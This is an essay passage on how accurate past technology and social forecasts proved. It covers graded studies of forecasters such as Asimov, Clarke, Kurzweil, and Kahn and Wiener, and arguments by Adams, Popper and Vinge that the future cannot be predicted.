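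The objection is reasonable, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Andrew Odlyzko and others later proposed that a network's value grows more like *n* log *n*, because each extra connection is worth less than the last. By that formula, a network that grows from one million users to ten million becomes about 12 times as valuable instead of 100 times, but it is still worth slightly more to each user. People also wanted the internet for searching, shopping and watching films, none of which requires having anything to say to a stranger. The number of users rose from about 361 million in 2000 to nearly two billion in 2010, according to Quartz.

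In 2013, Krugman said he had written the forecast for a *New York Times Magazine* anniversary issue, as if looking back from a century later, and had meant to be fun and provocative. He also said he claimed no special expertise in technology. But the forecast had appeared in another magazine, *Red Herring*. He later told the fact-checking site Snopes that he had confused two articles, had probably written the *Red Herring* one quickly, and had been trying to provoke but got it wrong. If he did write it quickly to provoke, it is weak evidence of what a careful economist could have foreseen.

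### Advertising and personal data

Almost none of these forecasters predicted that a few companies would offer most of the popular services free, collect data on billions of users and sell advertisers access to them. Meta, which owns Facebook, now gets about 98 per cent of its revenue from advertising. In 1994 Roberts, the former ARPANET leader, expected product listings, "not advertisements", to change how people buy things, according to Elon University. Larry Press, a professor of information systems, wrote that year that the internet grew from its edges, "free of centralized control", so anyone with a spare bedroom could open a business on it. He was right about opening a business, but customers gathered on a few large platforms because people want to be where their friends, sellers and buyers already are.

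Book and Frontani report that the predictions they studied hardly mention advertising. They also list an internet kept "free by way of advertising" as one of the two main ideas behind those predictions, which is hard to reconcile with that. At most, forecasters expected advertising to pay for services, but they did not ask what advertisers would want in return.

Many people foresaw that computers would gather personal information. A New Zealand Press Association report from August 1967 predicted home computers and the "disappearance of privacy" by 2000. Pool described linked records in 1968, and Baran wrote a paper that year on the engineer's duty to protect privacy (listed in The Wiert Corner, 2018). Licklider and Taylor imagined a personal program that would record what its owner bought, who the owner's friends were and whom the owner wanted to impress. They expected it to serve its owner,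 who would control access to the files.

The Institute for the Future came closer in 1982, when it warned that videotex would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about its occupants' preferences and behaviour. In 1993 the communications scholar Oscar Gandy described in *The Panoptic Sort* how companies already combined such records to rank people by their value as customers. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their own search engine, Google, began selling advertisements two years later.

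Forecasters may have missed the business model because they expected users to pay. Licklider and Taylor's $16 an hour is about $140 in 2023 money, more than any advertiser would have paid for an hour of an ordinary person's attention. In 2023 Meta earned about $227 from each Facebook user in the United States and Canada, or about $1.25 an hour if that user spent half an hour a day on the site. At the rate of decline Licklider and Taylor assumed for computing, costs would have fallen from $140 to $1.25 in about fourteen years. A forecaster in 1968 could therefore have worked out that advertising might one day pay for networks as it already paid for television, but not exactly when, because transmission costs were falling much more slowly than computing costs.

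## What large samples of graded forecasts show

To learn how often forecasters are right, someone has to collect many forecasts and grade all of them, including the dull ones. Famous hits and misses, such as those of Wells, Brodie and Krugman, cannot show that rate.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made while electricity and the car were spreading with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

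Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Edison's 1912 interview fits this pattern, since he correctly predicted the machines but his forecast about free time was wrong for half a century.

The grades date from 1976, and some might be different now. The 1899 newspaper article that imagined coin-operated charging points for electric cars would have looked plainly wrong in 1976 but looks more accurate today.

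### Devices and their effects

The Arb study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein provides a separate check on Wise's finding. Arb's graders sorted the three writers' nonfiction predictions into those about what a technology could do, how it would interact with the economy, and how it would interact with culture. *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives results for all predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and for those about technical capabilities alone. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the results for predictions about the economy and culture.

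| Writer | Right about capabilities | Right about economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted effects less accurately than capabilities. If the predictions were independent, chance would produce an overall gap this large only about once in 500 times. But they are not fully independent, because Clarke made most of them and one writer's predictions tend to be right or wrong together. Vagueness does not seem to explain the gap. The table leaves out predictions that the graders called ambiguous or near misses, and these were slightly less common for effects (13 per cent) than for capabilities (17 per cent).

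Some of the gap probably arises because a prediction about a device's social effects usually fails if the device never arrives. If every predicted effect depended on a device, and 51 per cent of the devices arrived, a 35 per cent hit rate for effects would mean that the writers were right about 69 per cent of the effects whose devices arrived. That figure is too high, since many of their predictions concerned technologies that already existed. Still, the calculation suggests that effects may be easier to forecast once a device is known to work, as they were for the engineers who had already seen electric motors running in factories.

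*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), a study led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compares early forecasts about the telephone, mainly about its social effects, with what followed. Pool and his colleagues thought the best forecasters considered who would pay for a telephone and why, as well as the technology. In March 1878, for example, when the first commercial exchange was only two months old, Alexander Graham Bell described a network that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office. But forecasters like Bell had an advantage because they were helping to build the system they described. The study also covers only one technology, which succeeded, so it cannot show how often people expect large effects from inventions that fail.

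### Computers were easier than most things

In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale ("Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?"). About 45 per cent passed, with an average rating of "Okay" or better, according to Muehlhauser (2017).

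This rule was fairly strict, since a forecast failed even if six judges rated it "Okay" and only two rated it "Not Yet". The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Their ratings for human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, while in every other field less than about half did. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright argues that this was because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967 and continued to do so. This supports structural prediction, since the successful forecasts were based on falling costs. But lasting trends are easier to identify in hindsight. The ratio of energy use to national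 output also looked steady in the 1960s, which misled Weinberg and many others.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the hundred claims on their list, but fewer than half came true. Even if they meant only that each claim had a good chance, Muehlhauser points out that they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83 per cent, to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the first hundred more likely than that.

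Military forecasts show a similar difference between fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 predictions about 2020 from five publications published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

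An average of 0.76 is impressive, but the scoring rules were lenient. A prediction counted as true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge. They worked for the Army's research laboratory and concluded that such forecasts could help managers decide what research to fund, so they had some interest in a good result. But a perfect score was impossible because some predictions contradicted each other. For example, one forecaster expected laser weapons on aircraft by 2020, and another expected none.

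The researchers did not grade forecasts about how armies would fight, which they considered outside the scope of their study, though they thought many of these were "exceptionally prescient".

### Why the hit rates cannot be compared

Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded forecasts by their dates and tested nine possible influences on accuracy. The study found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon mattered. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts.

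Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same research group to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. About 35 per cent of those 435 had succeeded. This time, the success rate barely varied with range, at 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead and 36 per cent for those more than twenty years ahead.

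The sharp fall after ten years may therefore have been peculiar to the first sample. But both studies also graded distant forecasts more leniently. A forecast counted as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, which allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one.

The same forecast can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a device would exist in 2020. If it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, but Mullins would count it as a failure because the device came too early. If it appeared in 2028, the grades would be reversed.

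| Forecasts graded | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way, by 1976 | Under half |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies for 2020 | A tested system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |
| 435 long-range forecasts on many subjects | Event close enough to the predicted date | 35% |
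| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Judged right, with unclear cases left out | 44% |

The same book can get different grades. Mullins checked 32 of the forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's book, a different set from Albright's hundred, and gave 37.5 per cent a passing grade. Crabtree's figure of about 80 per cent for Wells, reported in The Wilson Quarterly, included predictions that were only partly right.

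The questions also vary in difficulty. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which experts sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen by 2011 and nine that would not. The experts got 13 right, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each would get half right on average, and would match or beat the experts about 5 per cent of the time. A guess is much less likely to be right when the forecast names a date. Mullins put the chance at 21 per cent, but this figure depends on assumptions about the range of years in which an event might happen. Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he did not find this baseline convincing.

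Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, but the results do not support this. In the sample used for this test, forecasts from panels of experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for guesses. The test showed only that the expert forecasts were not significantly worse than guessing. All of them came from a single 1964 study, so their poor result may reflect that study more than the method.

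Differences within a study are more informative, because the same people graded everything by the same rule. Mullins found that 41 per cent of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 37 per cent for technology and 18 per cent for the economy. Population changes slowly, and most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. The gap between the population and economic forecasts is too large to attribute to chance, but the economic forecasts also relied more on scenarios, which did worse than trend analysis.

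All these hit rates also leave out developments that forecasters failed to mention. A writer who correctly predicted ten minor gadgets but never mentioned the internet would score 100 per cent.

### Fine or poor?

Karnofsky concluded from the Arb results that the record of futurists was "fine". Asimov was right in 44 per cent of the cases that the graders could settle and Clarke in 47 per cent. Karnofsky called Heinlein's record bad and put it closer to 35 per cent, though his own table gives 32. Leech was slightly less positive, writing that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

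The software engineer Dan Luu gave much lower marks to a different group. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, with four of 59 predictions right, and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. The business writer Patrick Dixon did best of the futurists Luu could score, with 10 per cent. Luu found others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, mostly too vague to score.

Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu comes from whom they sampled. Karnofsky chose three novelists for whom forecasting was a sideline, whereas Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom built their reputations on bold predictions. Kurzweil expected technology to improve at an accelerating rate in almost every field, so when that assumption failed, many of his predictions failed together.

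Differences in strictness explain some of the remaining gap. Arb's graders gave full marks to some passages that said only that something "may well" happen. Luu would not score such statements because he thinks they cannot be false. He also objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the count. If near misses and other ambiguous cases all count as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. These scores are still several times higher than Kurzweil's, and Luu accepts that even on a stricter count the three writers did better than the futurists he assessed.

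Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who does the grading. He has claimed to be right 86 per cent of the time. When volunteers graded his 1999 predictions about 2009, they found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, three came out as plainly true, 32 as plainly false and 70 somewhere in between. Averaging tends to produce middling scores when graders disagree, so 3 per cent is probably too low an estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy, but 86 per cent is far too high.

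Karnofsky and Luu also judge forecasters by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and he accepts a hit rate near half if the predictions were not obvious. This standard suited his purpose, which was to defend his own long-range forecasts against sceptics. Luu asks which forecasters and methods deserve trust. He points out that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used, so they do little to support Kurzweil's bolder predictions.

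To settle this, someone would need to measure how hard each prediction was when its author made it. Arb's graders tried, rating difficulty from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for "prescient". But Clarke got 58 per cent of his difficult predictions right and 45 per cent of the others, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. With a good measure of difficulty, forecasters should usually do worse on the difficult predictions. The graders may have rated a detailed prediction as more difficult when they knew it had come true.

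So neither verdict holds for forecasters in general. Karnofsky has shown that intelligent amateurs can do much better than Luu's futurists, but not that the amateurs' predictions were hard to make. Luu's scores are a good reason to distrust people who apply one large idea to everything.

### Does expertise help?

Luu thinks good forecasters know their subject in depth. His examples include Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood early how important the web browser would become, and Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of his 2004 predictions about the software industry right. But Luu admits that he chose these people from memory because they had done well, so his examples cannot show how often experts succeed. Wise studied a much broader sample and found no benefit from specific expertise.

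Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who estimated how likely various countries were to test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes.

The main measure was the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The last column below shows the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

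| Subject | Specialists | Others | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was 56 per cent lower than this benchmark, and the others' was 25 per cent lower. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and both groups beat the benchmark by about a quarter. As forecasts extended further into the future, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Both groups, like the forecasters of the 1960s, overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but the specialists did so by less.

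These results are encouraging for such distant forecasts, but they depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status by the study's definition, and observers already suspected all three. The specialists' advantage grew when the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also got the bomb, but disappeared when they assumed there had been a nuclear war. The team had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

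A nuclear test needs years of work on reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists know how to look for, while secession can depend on a sudden political collapse. This may be why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear tests but not secession, though two subjects are too few to be sure.

### Grading with language models

Of these nine studies, only those by Wise, Pool, Arb and Luu grade predictions about what technology would do to society. Only Wise and Arb separate predictions about effects from predictions about devices, so that readers can compare the two. Mullins graded forecasts of population and economic growth, and Tetlock's team graded forecasts of political events, but neither set out to test predictions about what a technology would change.

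One reason for the shortage is the amount of work involved. Arb needed about eight person-weeks to cover three writers, including five weeks to collect the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to automate the rest with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o1, both now superseded. He tested them on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. A typical run found ten of these and gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. GPT-4o extracted anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions from the same text, while o1 was more consistent.

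One article is a very small test. The models were generally harsher than Arb, so Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring their scores closer to Arb's. He expected that more examples could raise the agreement to about 90 per cent. A model tuned this way would reproduce Arb's leniency along with its judgement. A more useful test would have a model grade the same predictions under both Arb's rules and Luu's, to show how much of their disagreement comes from the rules and how much from the forecasters.

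## Past claims that the future could not be known

Some writers have claimed that no one can forecast past a certain point in history. That claim is itself a forecast, and it is wrong if someone before that point correctly predicted, with good reasons, a broad feature of the world after it.

### A break in 1917

The American historian Henry Adams thought history was speeding up. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that pace, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in ways no earlier mind could have imagined. He thought society would soon need a new kind of mind, subject to new laws.

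Ten more doublings would have made power 1,024 times greater at the end of the century than in 1900. The world's energy use rose about tenfold. Even if better machines tripled the work people got from each unit of energy, the work done would have risen only about thirtyfold. Adams was right about the direction, but he assumed that the fastest-growing quantity of his day would keep growing at the same rate.

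Adams gave dates in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he wrote in 1909. The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out when a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a gas, and Adams supposed that human thought also passes through phases. Each phase would last the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917. The next would last about four years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

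Scholars disagree about how seriously Adams meant this, but the arithmetic is meaningless because the answer depends on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years. The phase after that would last under eight months, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, four years before he wrote the essay. He added that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in about 2025. That date comes from the same formula, though it may impress readers who have watched the recent progress of AI.

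The year 1917 was certainly a turning point, as Russia had two revolutions and the United States entered the First World War. But Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, had described much of the upheaval in a six-volume study published in 1898, almost twenty years before Adams's break. He reasoned that modern rifles would force armies to dig in, turning a great war into a long stalemate that would lead to famine, bankruptcy and revolution. When the war began in 1914, many generals still expected it to be short. Bloch was too hopeful that governments would see the danger and avoid war, and he could not have known which crisis would start one.

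Adams made a better forecast in a private letter of 1905. He thought that within "another century or half century" explosives would "reach cosmic violence". The first hydrogen bomb exploded 47 years later.

### Wells and the heap of sand

Wells had already defended almost the opposite view in a January 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, later published as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913). He pointed out that geologists had recently learned to describe animals no human had ever seen, using fossils that had always been there to find. He argued that people could likewise infer the future from causes at work in the present.

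He thought no one could foresee an individual life. He compared the problem to a cartload of sand, where no one can tell where a particular grain will land but anyone can predict the shape of the heap. The same can be true of people if they decide separately. If 10,000 people each have an even chance of moving to the suburbs, the share who move will fall between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 times in 100. If they all copy one leader, the share will be either 0 or 100 per cent, and a larger crowd does not make it easier to predict which.

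Wells saw this difficulty. He said that emotions are contagious and that a Napoleon seems able to take over the whole heap. If such people mattered as much as they seemed to, forecasters could say only what would happen if people acted in certain ways. But Wells thought such people mattered very little, and The Spectator (1902) reported his view that the world would be much the same if Napoleon had never lived.

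He was probably wrong about that, at least for dictators. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of their deaths was close to random. Economic growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, but not after a democratic leader did. Wells's method is much better suited to forecasts like his one about the growth of suburbs, which depended on millions of separate decisions, than to forecasts of war.

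One other example in his lecture was a clear success. He thought it nearly inevitable that education would improve within two or three decades, although he mentioned only white populations. In the United States, the share of young people finishing high school rose from about 6 per cent in 1900 to nearly 30 per cent in 1930. He also expected a world state in a couple of hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, so that forecast cannot be judged yet.

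Even Wells thought there were limits to what could be foreseen. He called what would come after humanity "the most insoluble question in the whole world", and said that people could see nothing definite beyond the world state. He also admitted that science could not rule out a collision in space or a new disease that killed everyone, but he left these possibilities out of his forecasts by what he called an act of faith.

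### Von Neumann's predictions for 1980

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to describe the country in 1980. Most of their essays were cheerful, according to The Free Press. The exception was *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and the first modern computers, was then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission.

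He argued that people had used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits had stayed as slow as ever. Armies, companies and states had therefore spread over wider areas. This expansion had relieved many of the tensions that technology caused, but it could not continue once operations covered the whole earth, so he expected the years to 1980 to be dangerous and unstable. He declined to predict whether there would be a war, and said nobody could tell how the crisis would end.

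He still made several firm predictions. He had "no doubt" that computers would control industrial processes and help with planning, and they do. He also thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". Strauss had made a similar forecast the year before, and both were wrong.

His predictions about climate were partly right. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and total warming has since passed two degrees. But he mentioned this mainly as evidence that people could change the climate on purpose, perhaps by spreading dark material on ice to melt it. He expected such efforts to start within a few decades and warned of new forms of climatic warfare. American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam from 1967 to make supply routes muddy, and a 1977 treaty banned such methods in war. But no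 government has tried to control the climate on a large scale.

Von Neumann also thought scientists would soon understand the atmosphere well enough to predict the effects of intervening in it. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in measuring today's weather can grow until a forecast is useless. Forecasters now put the limit at about two weeks, though they can predict average conditions much further ahead, much as Wells thought one could predict the shape of a heap of sand but not where each grain would land.

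Von Neumann was most pessimistic about remedies. He argued that useful and harmful technologies are so closely related that nobody can ban one without the other. A ban would also have to apply worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their disputes. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Later events only partly support him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low, and nearly every country has phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer under a 1987 agreement. Substitutes were available, so the ban cost little. He was right that no general cure would appear, but he underestimated what governments could do about particular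 dangers without a world authority.

He concluded that the social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most early guesses about them are wrong. Arb's results for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein fit the second claim. The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because some correct forecasts, such as Wells's on suburbs, followed from reasons that still look sound.

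### The first singularity

In 1958, a year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam was paraphrasing and gave no date for the singularity, and "as we know them" is too vague to grade. He also did not write that the world after it would be unknowable.

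In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an answer. Steady doubling never reaches one, because the quantity is always finite. But suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20 years, so the formula gives infinity in year 20.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve of this kind for the world's population, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but the curve fitted the past well. It gave about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was just over 6 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when it was below 8 billion. Growth had slowed from the late 1960s as families had fewer children, and about 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. A formula with a singularity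 usually stops working before it gets there, as Adams's coal figures did, and the singularity is little evidence of whether people can foresee what happens instead.

### Popper's proof

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to show by logic that nobody can predict history. His target was what he called historicism, the belief of Marx and others that history follows laws which reveal its next stage. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he had worked out his main objections by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had now refuted it:

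1. **Knowledge shapes history.** The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of events.
2. **Nobody can predict future knowledge.** No rational or scientific method can tell us now what we will discover later.
3. **So nobody can predict history.** There can be no science of history that works like theoretical physics.

The second step depends on a contradiction. Mises Wire explains that if we could predict what people will know in the future, we would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, a person who could write down next century's physics today would already have discovered it.

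This proof is convincing about the content of a discovery, but a forecaster often needs to know only that a discovery will come, or what it will make possible. Licklider and Taylor expected computing to keep getting cheaper without knowing how engineers would manage it. They were forecasting the results of future knowledge, and their forecast held up for decades. The proof therefore does not show that all such trends are unpredictable, although it gives no reason to trust them either.

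Popper exempted conditional predictions, which state what will happen under given conditions. In 1896, for example, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by five or six degrees Celsius. The best modern estimate is about three degrees, but a century of new physics has not overturned the direction or the mechanism he described. He could not know how much coal and oil people would burn, since that depended on later inventions.

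The researcher Max Daniel raised a similar objection in a debate about planning for the far future. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a 2021 defence of Popper, summarises Daniel's point that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-run predictions. Popper could accept this for the planets, which human knowledge has not affected so far. The climate is a mixed case because people's inventions change it.

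Popper's criticism also does not rule out predictions based on limits. Whatever people learn, they will still have 24 hours in a day, and Brodie's argument that cities could not be protected from atomic bombs did not depend on the details of later weapons. Such a forecast fails only if a discovery removes the limit. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) discussed where Popper's criticism goes too far and how researchers might make the study of the distant future falsifiable.

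Popper's argument is strongest where an outcome depends on what people will discover. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists split uranium just over five years later. When Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1914, he had no way to know which element would work or when anyone would find out.

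### Vinge's wall

Popper's argument applies to every period of history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that one particular event would make forecasting much harder than it had ever been:

1. **People will create minds greater than their own.** Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
2. **Those minds will speed up progress.** They may also create still greater minds, in less time.
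3. **We cannot model minds greater than ours.** They will differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.
4. **Their decisions will shape the world.** Our old models will therefore fail.

The first two steps were not new. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines. He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. The period Vinge predicted has not ended, and AI has advanced so quickly that it is too early to call his dates wrong.

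For the third step he admitted he had "only analogies". He still made some predictions about the later world, expecting its minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows. He predicted that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work in the years before it. He also said that people vastly underestimated the internet, at a time when few had heard of it. He derived several of his forecasts from costs and competition, including his prediction that laws against advanced AI would fail because anyone who ignored them would gain an advantage.

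*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea, and 13 did. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that calling the world after the singularity unpredictable is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can know anything useful about that world, not merely that nobody does yet. He added that if this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the change go well. This consequence makes the claim important, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

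Bostrom's better reply was to make predictions. Physics limits how fast anything can travel, so he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, economics would describe some of their behaviour. And if the builders of a superintelligence succeeded in giving it their own values, anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what it would try to bring about.

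Hanson disputed the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can reason about many kinds of mind, including ones more capable than their own. He expected prediction to become gradually harder the further ahead people looked, with no point at which it suddenly became impossible. Finney (1998), in the same discussion, thought that even ants can predict some of what people do.

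Vinge softened his claim in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), saying only that superhuman minds would produce progress that was "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson, in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and focused on how fast Vinge expected the change to be. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become unrecognisable in a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

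Hanson argued that history did not fit the idea that faster thinking was what sped up progress. He said progress had accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and had barely accelerated in the twentieth century although computers became enormously faster. His point about computers is weaker than it looks, because twentieth-century computers did calculations for researchers but did not take over the research.

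Chess shows that much of Vinge's third step can be true without making the future unknowable. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, because anyone who could would play as well as they do. We can still predict that such a program will beat any human in a long match, because its rating is at least 700 points higher. By the standard formula, a player 700 points behind can expect 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7 per cent, of the points.

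That prediction is possible only because we know the program is trying to win. If we did not know its aim, we could infer very little from its strength about where the pieces would end up. Bostrom's forecast from values has the same weakness, and he acknowledged that builders might mistakenly create a superintelligence with goals they never intended. Physical limits would still apply, but knowing them would rule out far fewer outcomes than knowing its goals would.

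## Which kinds of prediction held and which failed

Vinge's critics thought that reasoning from physical limits, costs and motives would still work after superhuman minds arrived. Forecasts about earlier changes give some idea of when such reasoning works. We can use the grades below to test three hypotheses. The first is that structural predictions are more accurate than detailed ones. The second is that forecasts hold when few actors face clear incentives and fail when many people can adapt in many ways. The third is that forecasters err by assuming the rest of society won't change. A dash means the forecaster gave no number or date to grade.

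| Forecast | Kind | Mechanism the forecaster gave | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1901: London will spread out | Structural | People travel up to an hour to work, and vehicles get faster | Right | Partly | Right | Right |
| Kropotkin, 1912: industry will scatter | Structural | Wires carry cheap power anywhere | Partly | – | Wrong | Partly |
| Edison, 1912: housework will shrink | Structural | Machines do each task faster | Partly | – | – | Partly |
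| Pinchot, 1925: a power monopoly that no state can regulate | Structural | Mergers pay, and state law stops at the border | Right | Partly | – | Right |
| Henderson, 1925: leaded petrol nearly universal before anyone notices the harm | Structural | Lead poisoning develops slowly | Right | Right | – | Right |
| Brodie, 1946: fear of retaliation can restrain nuclear powers | Structural | Nobody can defend cities, but bombs can survive to strike back | Right | – | – | Probably right |
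| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: online communities of shared interest | Structural | Computing gets cheaper, and specialists live far apart | Right | – | Wrong | Right |
| Barlow, 1996: governments cannot rule the internet | Structural | It has no borders, and its users have no bodies there | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945: rivals catch up with the American bomb in three or four years | Detailed | The basic physics is common knowledge | Right | – | Right | Partly |
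| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962: 734 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 2000 | Detailed | Energy use keeps growing, and reactors win 30 per cent of it | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kennedy, 1963: 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1975, unless efforts succeed | Detailed | More countries become able to build a bomb | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Institute for the Future, 1982: two-way text in 40 per cent of American homes by 2000 | Detailed | Households take up videotex | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

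These twelve forecasts are not a random sample, so their overall hit rate can't show how accurate forecasts were in general. They allow only rough comparisons between kinds of forecast. Some of the grades are also debatable. For example, Edison gets "partly" for direction because women's housework fell but men's rose.

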